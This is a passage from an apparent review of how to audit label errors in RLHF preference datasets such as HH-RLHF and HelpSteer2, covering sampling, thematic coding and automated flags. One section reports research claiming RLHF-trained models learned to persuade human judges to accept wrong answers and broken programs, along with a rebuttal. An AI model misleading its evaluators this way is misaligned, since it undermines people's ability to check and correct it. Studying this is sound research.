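Yeh and colleagues drew 40 pairs from each of the four groups, 20 from the harmless part of the dataset and 20 from the helpful part, according to the first version of their paper (October 2024). The version published in 2025 at ICML, a machine-learning conference, describes a random draw, but the sample appears to be the same.

Drawing equally from groups of unequal size is a sensible way to collect examples of bad labels, but it over-represents some of the data. The group with the least agreement makes up about 7% of the dataset but 25% of the sample, and the harmless part makes up about 27% of the dataset but 50% of the sample.

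A sample like this needs weights before it can describe the whole dataset. The auditor multiplies each group's error rate by that group's share of the dataset and adds up the results. The following error rates are invented, to show how much this can matter:

| Committee's agreement with the human label | Share of dataset | Invented error rate | Contribution to the weighted rate |
|---|---|---|---|
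| Lowest | 7.11% | 65% | 4.6 points |
| Second lowest | 18.66% | 20% | 3.7 points |
| Second highest | 37.16% | 10% | 3.7 points |
| Highest | 37.07% | 5% | 1.9 points |

The plain average of the four error rates is 25%, the same as the audit's headline figure. The weighted rate is about 14%.

The true rate could be higher or lower than 25%, which is 40 contradicted labels out of 160. The weighted rate would be 7% if all 40 had come from the smallest group and 37% if they had all come from the largest. If the committee can spot bad labels, more of the 40 came from the low-agreement groups, and the weighted rate is below 25%. The same reasoning applies to the 25% of pairs in which both responses were bad, but the surplus of harmless pairs may matter more there because many of those conversations contain two harmful replies. An auditor could correct for both imbalances by weighting eight groups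 of 20 pairs instead of four groups of 40.

Even a truly random sample of 160 pairs would give only a rough estimate. The usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the rate found in the sample and n is the number of pairs. With p at 25% and n at 160, the margin is about 7 points either way, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 18% to 32%. Reducing the margin to 3 points would take about 800 pairs, or 2,400 judgments by three auditors.

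For the weighted rate of 14% in the invented example, the margin would be about 5 points. Most of this uncertainty comes from the two large groups, where each sampled pair represents almost 1% of the dataset. One misjudged pair there changes the estimate about five times as much as one in the smallest group. The margin covers only error from random sampling, not any mistakes the auditors made.

### Other estimates for HH-RLHF

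Four other projects have measured the quality of HH-RLHF. Their results range from 15% to almost 90%, mainly because they counted different things.

Only one of the four, by Liu and colleagues, re-labelled a large part of the dataset. They had GPT-4 choose the better response in every pair four times, and accepted its choice when at least three of the four answers matched. GPT-4's choice differed from the human label on 20,938 of the 76,256 training pairs, or 27%. They removed toxic, ambiguous, duplicate and empty pairs and released the rest as a cleaned dataset, CHH-RLHF.

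This 27% doesn't confirm the 25% from Yeh and colleagues, because the two figures describe different data. Half of the pairs in the smaller audit came from the harmless part. The training pairs that GPT-4 judged seem to come almost entirely from the helpful part. Only 634 of them (under 1%) counted as toxic, compared with 903 of the 2,307 pairs (39%) in a harmless test set. Liu and colleagues describe another of their test sets as a mixture of all the data types, but its counts almost exactly match the combined counts of two helpful test sets.

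The rate of disagreement also varied between subsets. GPT-4's choice differed from the human label for 23% of pairs in the basic helpful test set and 42% in the "online" one, for which Anthropic's annotators had talked to later, better-trained models. The responses in the online pairs were probably closer in quality, so the higher rate doesn't necessarily mean the labelling was more careless.

GPT-4's four answers are also a weaker safeguard than they appear. The printed instructions list the chosen response first. If the researchers used them in that form, any bias towards the first or second response affected all four answers in the same way. The instructions also give helpfulness and harmlessness equal weight, whereas the annotators of the harmless part judged only harmfulness.

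Chehbouni and colleagues checked whether the chosen responses in the harmless part of the dataset are actually harmless. They classified a random sample of 4,200 themselves, about a tenth of the total. Only 11.8% were acceptable, meaning the assistant refused for safety reasons or explained why the subject was harmful. Another 43.7% were harmful, and the remaining 44.5% were unhelpful, usually because the model failed to understand the request or produced nonsense.

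These figures show how often annotators had no good option. They are not error rates, because the researchers looked only at the chosen response and deliberately did not question the annotator's choice. A harmful response can still deserve its label if the alternative was worse. The 39% of harmless test pairs that Liu and colleagues removed as toxic is similar, although GPT-4 did the judging.

A second round of judgments on 400 responses produced almost the same totals, with 184 unhelpful responses in one set and 183 in the other, but Cohen's kappa was only 0.50. With categories of these sizes, that means the two judgments differed on roughly 120 responses, and disagreements in one direction largely cancelled those in the other. An audit can therefore give a fairly stable total for a dataset even when its verdicts on individual items are too uncertain to justify correcting them one by one.

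The highest published noise rate for HH-RLHF is 38.97%, from *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026). The paper used Cleanlab, an open-source software tool that flags a label when a classifier trained on the data confidently predicts a different one. Cleanlab flagged 125,334 of 321,600 samples. HH-RLHF has 160,800 training pairs, exactly half the number of samples, so the tool seems to have checked each response separately, with chosen responses labelled good and rejected ones labelled bad.

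That would inflate the estimate. If both responses in a pair are poor, the chosen one looks mislabelled as good, and if both are fine, the rejected one looks mislabelled as bad. Most of the chosen responses that Chehbouni and colleagues read would look mislabelled by this standard, even if the annotator had been careful. The rates for other datasets fit this explanation. Pan and colleagues report 1.4% to 6.1% for three datasets with scores for individual responses, but 47.8% for SHP, which, like HH-RLHF, consists of pairwise preferences. They describe the flagged samples only as potentially noisy, and use the rate mainly to decide how much data their training method should ignore.

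*First-Order In-Context Shapley* (Song, Watson and colleagues, 2026), the most recent audit, began by searching the 160,800 training pairs for suspicious ones. For each pair, it found the 15 pairs with the most similar prompts, then measured how the probability a language model gave to the human label changed when the model was first given one of those neighbours as a worked example. It flagged the 8,500 pairs (5.3%) with the most extreme scores. Some of these had labels that seemed normal until the model was given similar pairs with their human labels, and others had labels to which the model gave a very low probability even without examples.

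Another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared each flagged pair with the neighbour that contradicted it most. It confirmed a contradiction in 41% of these comparisons and judged the flagged pair itself mislabelled in 32.4%. In the same check on 1,490 random pairs, it judged 14.9% mislabelled.

The 14.9% is more useful than the 32.4% for judging the whole dataset because it comes from a random sample. At that rate, about 24,000 of the training pairs would fail the check, so the 2,750 faulty pairs that the search flagged are only about one in nine of the total. The random rate isn't very precise, because it ranged from about 15% to 20% across the researchers' different checks. Showing Gemini the most contradictory neighbour may also have made it more likely to judge a pair faulty.

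| Project | What it judged | Judge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yeh and colleagues | 160 pairs, drawn equally from four agreement groups | Three lab members | Rejected response better in 25%, both bad in 25% |
| Liu and colleagues | 76,256 training pairs, apparently almost all helpful | GPT-4 | Label contradicted in 27% |
| Chehbouni and colleagues | 4,200 chosen responses from the harmless part | The researchers | 43.7% harmful, 44.5% unhelpful |
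| Pan and colleagues | 321,600 samples, apparently single responses | Cleanlab | 39% flagged |
| Song and colleagues | 1,490 random training pairs, each next to a contradictory neighbour | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14.9% at fault |

None of the five studies had people re-label a random sample of pairs from the whole dataset, so there is still no dependable estimate of HH-RLHF's error rate. Song and colleagues' estimate of 15% to 20% is probably the closest, but it relies on one model's judgment.

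### What a model-based flag can show

A model flags a label when it doesn't fit the patterns the model has learned. This can reveal problems that a person reading one pair at a time would miss. In the audit by Song and colleagues, some labels looked unremarkable until the model was also given the neighbouring pairs. Filters that scored each pair alone missed over 99% of these labels.

A label can be flagged as a poor fit for reasons other than error, and the flag doesn't show which reason applies. An annotator with an uncommon but settled preference will often contradict the majority of similar pairs, and so will one who responded to an unusual detail in the conversation. Three language models that Song and colleagues tested disagreed with about 37% of the human labels in the test set, far more than the 18.4% that Gemini judged faulty in a random sample of that set.

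A label can also be wrong without being flagged. Gemini found errors in 11% of the pairs with the least suspicious scores. Mistakes that most annotators share are especially hard to detect this way, because similar pairs contain the same mistake, which makes it look normal.

Checking the flags with a second model helps, but the result depends on which model is used. Song and colleagues gave the flagged pairs from the test set to models from three companies, and all three gave the same answer on only 48% of them. Gemini confirmed 191 errors, at least two models confirmed 118, and all three confirmed 38. The researchers say the models differed mainly in how readily they called a label wrong, which is also a common reason people disagree. They also acknowledge that models that agree may share assumptions from similar training.

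Chehbouni and colleagues trained a classifier on their own 4,200 judgments to extend the audit to the whole harmless part of the dataset. On held-out responses, it recognised 81% of the harmful ones and 79% of the unhelpful ones, but only 52% of the acceptable ones. Acceptable responses were the rarest category and the one that depended most on context.

Flags are therefore most useful for deciding which pairs people should read first. Auditors should mix the flagged pairs with random ones and hide which are which, since people are more likely to find fault with a pair they know was flagged. The random pairs give an estimate of the share of bad labels in the whole dataset, and comparing them with the flagged pairs shows whether the flags found bad labels better than chance.

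## Coding the reasons for unreliable labels

After re-judging a sample, auditors have a list of contradicted or disputed labels and a short note on each verdict. To learn what went wrong and how often, they need to sort those notes by cause, usually with thematic coding. A coder tags each case with a short description of what happened (a code), then groups related codes into broader causes (themes).

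Thematic analysis comes from qualitative social research, where people use it on interviews, websites and television programmes. Its best-known guide, *Using thematic analysis in psychology* (Braun and Clarke, 2006), sets out six phases: getting to know the data, coding, looking for themes, reviewing them, defining and naming them, and writing up. An audit usually adds a second coder to check that someone else can apply the same codes.

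### From notes to themes

The coder first reads all the pairs and notes without tagging anything, because a code that suits the first ten cases may not suit the next fifty. The coder then goes through the cases again and writes a code for each, staying close to what the notes say. Here are three invented cases:

| Prompt and responses | Auditors' notes | Code | Theme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convert 350°F to Celsius. Chosen: 210°C. Rejected: about 177°C. | All three auditors note that the chosen answer is wrong. | Identifiable error | Annotator mistake |
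| How do I back up my phone? Chosen: two sentences. Rejected: twelve numbered steps. | "Short and does the job." "A beginner would need the steps." "Second one is far too long." | Concise or detailed | Different criteria |
| My keys are locked in my car. Both responses explain how to open the door. The chosen one adds a warning about other people's cars. | "Both fine, this happens to everyone." "Both bad, this helps thieves." "The warning makes the first one acceptable." | Level of harm | Different thresholds |

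The coder then writes a codebook, which defines each code and theme. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a project on tutoring transcripts, has a good format. Each entry has an explanation, examples, non-examples, and borderline cases ("near-hits" and "near-misses").

A second coder applies the codebook to new cases without seeing the first coder's answers. The cases should be new because the first coder wrote the codebook to fit the old ones. The two then calculate their agreement, usually as a kappa, discuss the cases they coded differently, and rewrite the codebook entries that caused the disagreements.

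Coders would probably disagree about the phone case. A second coder could reasonably tag it "lack of context", because one auditor's note depends on whether the user is a beginner. The coders might add a rule that the theme is "lack of context" if one fact about the user would make the auditors agree, and "different criteria" if they would still disagree. The case may well change theme under that rule, although nobody has changed their mind about the responses.

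Braun and Clarke object to the common claim that themes "emerge" from data, since the researcher decides which patterns matter. For this reason, *Everything changes… well some things do*, which looks back on their guide, renamed the phase "searching for themes" as "generating initial themes". Braun and Clarke also distinguish their own interpretive approach from one that relies on a codebook and one that aims at reliable coding. Audits of preference data mostly borrow from the latter two. An auditor can take Braun and Clarke's warning seriously without accepting their whole philosophy, because a high kappa shows that two people can apply the same categories, which they could do even if the categories misdescribed the causes.

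Their guide also cautions against treating the most frequent theme as the most important. In Clarke's research on talk shows about lesbian and gay parents, the six key themes appeared in as few as 2 and as many as 22 of the 26 shows. Auditors need counts to help decide where to spend money, but a rare disagreement over dangerous advice may deserve more attention than a common one over bullet points.

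### The six sources in HH-RLHF

The best-known codebook for preference data comes from the audit of 160 HH-RLHF pairs. Using the pairs and the auditors' notes, the coders gave each case one code and grouped the codes into six themes, which they call sources of unreliability.

| Source of unreliability | Codes |
|---|---|
| Annotator mistakes | Identifiable mistakes; blank notes |
| High subjectivity and lack of context | Requests for recommendations; greetings and closings; open-ended prompts |
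| Different criteria | Concise or detailed; direct but imprecise answer or clarifying question; formal or casual tone; different types of flaw |
| Different thresholds | Level of harm; potential harm; tolerance for off-topic content; grammar and spelling errors |
| Harmful suggestions in both responses | Toxic language; encouraging illegal actions; encouraging risky behaviour |
| Misinformation or irrelevance in both responses | Invented or nonsensical content; incorrect information; off-topic content |

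Most of the codes are easy to recognise in a new dataset, but a few are debatable. "Blank notes" covers cases where the auditors wrote nothing, usually because the mistake was obvious. But auditors in a hurry also write nothing, so this code can count a label as a mistake without evidence. Pairs of greetings count as subjective here, whereas Ghafouri and colleagues concluded that people have no real preference between greetings.

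*How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?* (Yeh, Tao and colleagues, 2024), the first version of the audit paper, gives the share of each source for three kinds of case. In the first, all eight models in the reward-model committee contradicted the original label, and most auditors also disagreed with it. In the second, most auditors judged both responses bad. In the third, the auditors disagreed with one another. The 2025 version omits the shares for the first kind.

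| Source | Committee and auditors oppose the label | Both responses bad | Auditors disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator mistakes | 64% | 0% | 2% |
| Subjectivity and lack of context | 6% | 0% | 28% |
| Different criteria | 6% | 25% | 29% |
| Different thresholds | 6% | 0% | 37% |
| Harmful suggestions in both | 9% | 39% | 0% |
| Misinformation or irrelevance in both | 9% | 36% | 4% |

### Why the choice of cases decides the causes

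Mistakes account for 64% of the cases in one column and 2% in another, mainly because of how the researchers selected the cases. Yeh and colleagues define a mistake as a clear case in which the auditors can argue that the rejected response was better. In the 64% column, most auditors had already judged the rejected response better, and the scores of eight reward models supported that judgment. In the 2% column, the auditors disagreed with one another, so hardly any case could meet the definition and the coders had to look for explanations among the other sources.

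The results in the middle column follow even more directly from how its cases were chosen. Most auditors had already answered "both bad" for these cases, and the coders attributed 75% of the cases to harmful, false or irrelevant content in both responses. They attributed the remaining 25% to different criteria, presumably because the two responses were bad in different ways.

The share of unreliability attributed to mistakes therefore depends on the mix of cases examined. An auditor who pooled equal numbers of the three kinds of case would attribute 22% to mistakes. With eight disputed cases for every one of each of the other two kinds, the figure would be 8%. Neither figure describes HH-RLHF, because nobody knows how common the three kinds are in the whole dataset, and a pair can belong to more than one.

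The percentages in the first column fit a total of 33 cases, 21 of them mistakes, out of the 40 pairs sampled from the group in which every model contradicted the label. That group makes up about 7% of HH-RLHF, so mistakes that every model contradicts would affect roughly 4% of the dataset. Mistakes where at least one model agreed with the annotator would add to this figure.

Most of the disputed cases must have been two-to-one splits. There were at least 40 disputed cases, since a share as small as 2% requires that many, but the three auditors gave three different answers on fewer than 5% of the 160 pairs, or at most seven. Some of the two-to-one splits may have come from one auditor misreading a response. The codebook has no code for an auditor's mistake, so the 37% for thresholds probably includes a few.

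### Ten reasons for diverging preferences

Zhang and colleagues started from disagreement between annotators, so they did not need a committee or new verdicts. They used 100 random diverging pairs each from MultiPref and HelpSteer2 to develop ten categories of reasons, grouped into four classes. They allowed several categories per pair because a pair can diverge for several reasons at once.

| Class | Category | What people disagree about | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
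|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task underspecification | Task underspecification | Which reading of an unclear prompt to answer | 20% | 22% |
| Response style | Verbosity | How much detail and explanation to give | 38% | 44% |
| Response style | Format | Paragraphs, lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Response style | Aesthetic taste | Which piece of creative writing is better | 14% | 22% |
| Response style | Complexity | How much the user already knows | 10% | 10% |
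| Refusals | Safety | Whether to refuse on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Capabilities | Whether to refuse because the model can't do the task | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | Comply or refuse | An answer against a refusal | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Refuse or refuse | Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Errors | Invented facts, broken output and other faults | 14% | 24% |

The percentages add up to 161% for MultiPref and 162% for HelpSteer2, so the average pair falls into about 1.6 categories. In one MultiPref pair, the user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. The first response lists factors to consider in 356 words, and the second says in 53 words that it depends on personal taste. Zhang and colleagues use the pair to illustrate verbosity, but someone could equally prefer one response for its format.

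Three of the researchers then each coded 50 new pairs per dataset. Their kappa was 0.59 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2. This measure is strict because two coders count as agreeing only if they chose exactly the same set of categories. If one chose verbosity and the other chose verbosity and format, that counts as complete disagreement.

The researchers therefore also calculated Krippendorff's alpha with MASI, a measure that gives partial credit for overlapping sets. MASI multiplies the share of categories the sets have in common by a factor that depends on how they overlap. Here the coders share one category out of two, and the factor is 2/3 because one set contains the other, so their answers count as one-third similar. Alpha was 0.68 on MultiPref and 0.62 on HelpSteer2, so some of the coders' disagreements were over whether to add a further category.

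Zhang and colleagues report that factors such as verbosity, complexity and unclear prompts play a part in more than 75% of disagreements. They conclude that most disagreements reflect individual tastes rather than annotation errors, and so argue against training reward models as if disagreement were noise. Their figures support a weaker conclusion. Errors in the responses played a part in almost a quarter of the HelpSteer2 pairs, and a pair can be placed in several categories, so the same pair can count towards both this figure and the 75%.

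The choice of examples also affects how often each reason for disagreement appears. MultiPref includes prompts from the harmless part of HH-RLHF, which probably explains why disputes between two refusals make up 20% of its diverging pairs and none of HelpSteer2's. In a later experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained a model to predict which responses divide annotators and used it to search WildBench, a benchmark of real user prompts. They read the 50 prompts the model ranked as most divisive, and 21 (42%) involved a choice between complying and refusing. That category accounted for 4% or 5% of the diverging pairs in their random samples.

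### Where the two schemes line up

The two sets of percentages aren't comparable, because one allows a single code per case and the other allows several. Suppose a long, well-organised answer contains a false claim and the alternative is short and correct. A coder limited to one code has to decide whether the dispute is about detail or about the error. A coder allowed several can record both, which raises every cause's percentage for the same data.

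| Source in the HH-RLHF audit | Closest categories in Zhang and colleagues | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator mistakes | Errors | One is a slip by a person, the other a fault in a response |
| Subjectivity and lack of context | Task underspecification, aesthetic taste | Only the audit has a code for greetings |
| Different criteria | Verbosity, format, complexity | The audit also includes tone and clarifying questions |
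| Different thresholds | Safety, comply or refuse | The audit also covers off-topic content and grammar |
| Harmful suggestions in both | None | Diverging pairs were not judged for whether both fail |
| Misinformation or irrelevance in both | Errors, in part | One faulty response is enough for "errors" |

The word "error" is the easiest to misread. The 2% for mistakes in the disputed HH-RLHF cases is compatible with the 24% for errors in HelpSteer2 because the HelpSteer2 category is broader. For that category, Zhang and colleagues count pairs in which a response contains a fault that some annotators may have missed and others may have forgiven, so it includes both mistakes and differences in criteria or thresholds.

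More generally, many of their categories name a topic of disagreement, whereas the first four themes of the audit are meant to name its cause. Braun and Clarke make a similar distinction between a theme that only summarises a topic and one that expresses a shared idea. "Verbosity" is a topic, and annotators can disagree about a long answer because one of them values brevity, because they imagine different users, or because one stopped reading before the end. Each cause needs a different remedy, so an auditor who adopts the ten categories would benefit from adding a second code for the cause.

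Coders in both projects mostly attribute disagreements among auditors or annotators to differences in what people want or how they read the task, and seldom to carelessness.

### Small samples and inferred reasons

That agreement would be more convincing if the samples were larger. The 64% for mistakes comes from only 33 cases, so its margin of error is about 16 points. A share of 38% from 100 pairs has a margin of about 10 points, and the difference between 14% and 24% for errors in the two datasets could be due to chance.

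In both projects the researchers also coded the cases themselves. The auditors of HH-RLHF already knew the dataset, so they probably expected some of its typical faults. Yeh and colleagues measured agreement on the verdicts but not on the codes, so a second coder might have sorted the cases differently. Zhang and colleagues did measure agreement on the codes, using new pairs, but their three coders had worked on the same paper and may have shared assumptions that aren't written in the categories. A better test would use coders from outside the project who were given only the codebook.

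The most serious weakness is that nobody asked the original annotators for their reasons. Zhang and colleagues inferred them from the responses. The HH-RLHF auditors wrote down their own reasons, which directly support the codes for cases where they disagreed. But the crowdworker who gave the original label two years earlier may have had different reasons.

Coders who infer reasons this way tend to favour visible differences. If one response is seven times as long as the other, a coder will probably suggest length as the reason annotators disagreed. But many pairs that annotators agree on probably differ in length too. Zhang and colleagues built the taxonomy only from pairs on which annotators diverged, so it can't show whether length differences are more common in those pairs. Mixing in pairs with high agreement, without telling the coders which are which, would allow that comparison.

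An experiment would provide stronger evidence. A researcher could shorten the longer response to match the other, keeping as much of its content as possible, and show the new pair to similar annotators. If they now agree, length was probably the cause. Asking annotators to explain their choices takes less work, but psychologists have known since the 1970s that people often describe their own reasoning poorly.

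### Language models as coders

Small sample size is the weakness that automation can most easily fix, because a language model can apply a codebook to thousands of pairs if the codebook is clear enough.

He and colleagues tested a way to improve codebooks for this purpose. Two tutoring experts had spent six months refining a codebook in weekly meetings. The researchers took its earliest version and had six language models apply it to 6,595 utterances from tutoring sessions. They scored disagreement on each utterance by how evenly the votes were spread, from 0 if all six models chose the same label to 1 if all chose different ones. An even split between two labels scores 0.39.

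The experts then helped in one of three ways: editing changes that a model proposed, answering a model's questions about unclear rules, or labelling disputed utterances and explaining why. In the last two, a model rewrote the codebook using what the experts had said. Labelling with explanations worked best. Models using the resulting codebook matched the experts' agreed labels 64.9% of the time, compared with 57.8% for the codebook that had taken six months. Codebooks based on the experts' answers reached 60.5% at best. Two methods that revised the instructions automatically, without expert labels, did worse than the unrevised first version.

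The gain took only a few more hours of the experts' time, but they already knew the task well, so a team new to it should expect to need longer. The models still mislabelled more than a third of the utterances. The procedure would transfer easily from tutoring transcripts to preference pairs. Models would apply the six sources to a large sample, and people would read the pairs that the models label differently. The result would depend on how well people agree about the causes, and a kappa of 0.59 between colleagues suggests that many cases would be disputed.

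### Finding the reasons without a codebook

Other recent methods search the labels for patterns without a codebook. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-step method of this kind.

First, software converts each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracts one response's list from the other's. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder learns to rebuild these differences from 32 features, only about four of which are active for a typical pair. Next, a language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strongly active and describes what distinguishes the responses, for example "uses emojis". A second model applies the description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers discard the feature if this model's results don't match the feature's actual values. Finally, a regression estimates how much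 each feature changes a response's chance of being chosen, after controlling for response length.

The researchers applied this to seven datasets. In HH-RLHF, giving direct advice instead of asking a clarifying question raises a response's win rate by 7 percentage points. Expressing uncertainty or deflecting lowers it by 14 points, as does going along with violent or illegal requests. The audit's codebook lists direct answers against clarifying questions as a matter of differing criteria. People may differ on which they prefer, but the HH-RLHF labels lean towards the direct answer.

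On average, the features recovered 67% of a reward model's improvement over guessing. The researchers could also check the features against explanations that some annotators wrote for their choices in Community Alignment, a dataset with responses written to reflect different values. The hand-coded schemes had no such check. Another language model compared 5,000 of these explanations with the active features and found a match for 60.4%. Inactive features matched 33.3% of the time, so over half of the apparent success could be coincidence, but the gap still shows that the method picks up some of the reasons people give.

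A feature that predicts annotators' choices may not be the reason for them, as Movva and colleagues acknowledge. In the Community Alignment dataset, emphasising sustainability lowers a response's win rate by 34 points. Political opposition seems an unlikely explanation, since three-quarters of the annotators place themselves in the political centre or on the left. After reading examples, the researchers concluded that annotators rejected sustainability advice because it had little to do with the question.

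The features also depend on how developers generated the responses, because no method, manual or automatic, can find a preference for something that never varies within a pair. Annotators for PRISM and Community Alignment received the same instruction, to start conversations about values, but PRISM's responses came from 21 models and differ mostly in style, tone and willingness to engage. Community Alignment's responses came from a single model prompted to produce varied answers, and they differ more in content.

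If a dataset records who gave each label, the same approach can separate a general preference from one that divides annotators. Movva and colleagues used the annotator records in Community Alignment to estimate how much each feature's effect varies between annotators. The preference for lists over paragraphs varied by far the most. Most annotators preferred lists, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. Zhang and colleagues, who read pairs one at a time, also found that format was a common category in their taxonomy.

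*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) applies a similar technique to a reward model instead of the dataset. GPT-4o names each feature based on the texts that activate it, and the researchers sort the features by whether they align with human preferences or conflict with them. Among the features that align, one responds to calculation and programming and another to privacy and respect. This helps explain what a reward model has learned, but it is less directly about the annotators' own reasons than an analysis of the dataset.

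None of these automated methods is good at finding plain mistakes. Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding, because embeddings are unlikely to capture whether an answer is right. The wrong temperature in the first invented case would have almost the same embedding as the correct one, so a person or program still has to check the conversion to find the mistake.

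## Annotator mistakes

A label is a mistake if the annotator would withdraw it after looking at the pair again or learning a fact they had missed. Yeh and colleagues give an example from HH-RLHF in which a user says that board games are a great idea for a date and asks for other activities. The chosen response suggests board games again, while the rejected one suggests dancing, hiking and cooking together. The annotator presumably overlooked the word "other" and would change the label after rereading the question.

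Auditors can seldom ask annotators why they chose a label, so the shares that Yeh and colleagues attributed to mistakes (64% of one kind of case, 2% of another) cover labels that auditors would overturn, some of which the original annotators might have defended. In another HH-RLHF example, a user asks what to buy a dog for Christmas. The chosen response suggests asking the dog what it needs, and the rejected one suggests a dog bed and toys. All eight reward models in the committee scored the rejected response higher. The label may well be a misclick, but an annotator who found the chosen response funny would stand by it.

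Annotators can press the wrong button, misread the conversation or the question, put in too little effort, or miss an error they couldn't realistically have detected. The labels look the same whichever mistake produced them, but checks that catch one kind of mistake often miss another.

### Slips and misreadings

Slips are hard to count because a label doesn't show which button the annotator meant to press. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) showed crowdworkers pairs in which one response belonged to a different prompt. The workers rated the misplaced response lower more than 97% of the time, so slips, misreadings and inattention together caused errors in fewer than 3% of these comparisons. That is a rough upper limit on slips in easy cases. All the workers had perfect approval records on Prolific, a recruitment site, so a less selective project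 should probably expect more errors.

A confusing task can produce many more mistakes. In the harmless part of HH-RLHF, annotators were supposed to pick the *more harmful* response, so anyone who forgot and picked the safer one produced a reversed label. Song and colleagues found a test pair in which a user who has had a few drinks asks about driving home. The chosen response suggests a test drive, while the rejected one recommends a bus or an Uber. Song and colleagues blame an annotator who rewarded dangerous advice. But if the pair comes from the harmless part, as its subject suggests, the annotator may have meant to pick the safer answer and forgotten that the task was to pick the more harmful one.

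People can also read a response correctly and still misjudge parts of it. Hosking and colleagues' workers marked the misplaced responses as having more factual errors and self-contradictions, although they had been told to judge facts regardless of the prompt. The researchers suspect that people quickly form an overall impression, which then affects their answers to every question. Replacing "which is better?" with specific questions therefore won't entirely remove this problem.

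### Factual errors that annotators miss

Hosking and colleagues also tested whether a confident tone hides factual errors. They told five language models to write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides in either an authoritative or a cautious tone. Crowdworkers who had not seen these instructions marked errors, using Google or Wikipedia to check facts. The researchers carefully checked a subset of the responses themselves.

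| Tone the models were told to use | Responses with factual errors, according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None specified | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the authoritative responses, where the researchers found the most. The researchers' percentages seem to come from only 50 to 60 responses per tone, so the difference between 20.3% and 24.6% could be chance, but the gap between their percentages and the crowdworkers' is too large for that. Voting may explain part of the gap, because the researchers apparently kept the most common answer among several workers, which would erase an error that only one of them had spotted. The workers also had little reason to look anything up. They were paid 60 pence per pair and earned a median of just over £13 an hour, which implies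 that they spent roughly three minutes checking two responses for seven kinds of error.

Some employers have set similar limits for high-stakes questions. Fortune (2023) reported that contractors for Google had to assess answers about medication doses and state laws without specific expertise, with deadlines as short as three minutes. Their instructions included the line "You do not need to perform a rigorous fact check", according to Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*. One training example concerned doses of lisinopril, a blood pressure drug. An annotator could follow these instructions carefully and still endorse a wrong dose.

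More effort does not always prevent mistakes. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024), 35 experienced readers had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was correct, after seeing a language model argue for one of them. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge whether a program worked, and they could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts. After RLHF, the readers accepted 65–70% of the model's wrong answers, up from 41–47% before, and the students accepted 48% of its wrong programs, up from 30%.

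Researchers often cite the increase as evidence that RLHF teaches models to persuade people of falsehoods. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue that major bugs in the training setup may explain much of the increase. In the passage experiments, the training code cut the stories so short that the model usually couldn't have known the answer. When Chandna and colleagues corrected the problems in one experiment, they found no evidence for the original claim.

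The figures from before RLHF matter more for judging annotators, and they don't depend on this dispute. The readers did little better than chance, since someone guessing would accept half of the wrong answers. The questions were hard, though, because Wen and colleagues calculated these rates only on questions the model got wrong both before and after RLHF. Annotators who compare two responses have an extra clue, because responses that contradict each other can't both be right, but the annotators still have to work out which one is wrong.

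The problem also appears in newer preference data. Song and colleagues searched 8,433 HelpSteer2 responses with the top helpfulness score of 4 for any that shared a flaw with a similar, low-scored response. Gemini judged the scores contradictory in 18 of 70 suspicious pairs, compared with 4 of 70 control pairs. In one pair, two users asked for studies about road-reporting systems. The response that scored 4 listed citations the researchers could not verify, while the one that scored 1 gave equally unverifiable statistics. Because HelpSteer2 kept the annotations that agreed most with each other, several annotators probably accepted the same citations. The only evidence that these scores are wrong is Gemini's judgment and the researchers' own reading of such examples.

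### Low effort and chatbot use

Some annotators don't try to judge the responses. *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) quotes a contractor for several AI companies who either chooses at random or deliberately picks the worst output. The contractor doubted that this made much difference, because hundreds of other people were rating responses too.

Cox also interviewed three people who worked on OpenAI projects through outside firms. Two of them said that contractors had lost their jobs for using AI to do the work, and one described seeing AI use "all the time". Mercor, which had hired two of the three, said that when it confirms someone has done this, it removes them immediately. The interviews show that some contractors at a leading developer's suppliers use AI this way, but not how many labels are affected.

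An earlier case involved Scale AI, a large data-labelling firm. Futurism describes internal documents, obtained by the magazine *Inc.*, about a programme to train Google's AI systems in 2023 and 2024. Scale AI was supposed to staff the programme with subject experts, but contributors submitted gibberish, false information and GPT-generated text, and many still got paid. A Scale AI spokesperson told *Inc.* that the firm had safeguards to remove spam before delivery (statement reproduced in *AI Management*, 2025, a blog post), so it is unclear how much of the spam reached Google.

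The Scale AI spam was written work, which leaves evidence that a preference label doesn't. An annotator who pastes two responses into a chatbot and copies its choice submits only a click, unless the job also requires a written reason. The chatbot may be better than the annotator at spotting a false claim, but the developer then pays the human rate for an AI label that carries the chatbot's biases. Two annotators who consult the same chatbot will also tend to agree, which makes their labels look more reliable.

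### Quality checks and what they miss

Many projects screen annotators before they start work. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025), 15 applicants per language rated how certain 15 model responses sounded. The researchers kept the six whose ratings were closest to their own, then chose three based on how long they had taken. Mandarin applicants also had to write a sentence by hand, because bots were especially common. Screening like this removes careless annotators, but it also favours those who already see the task as the researchers do.

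Passing a test doesn't guarantee consistent work either. *On Improving Summarization Factual Consistency from Natural Language Feedback* (2022) used only workers who had passed a qualification test. Their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.56 on whether a summary added unsupported information, but only 0.19 on whether it misrepresented information in the source.

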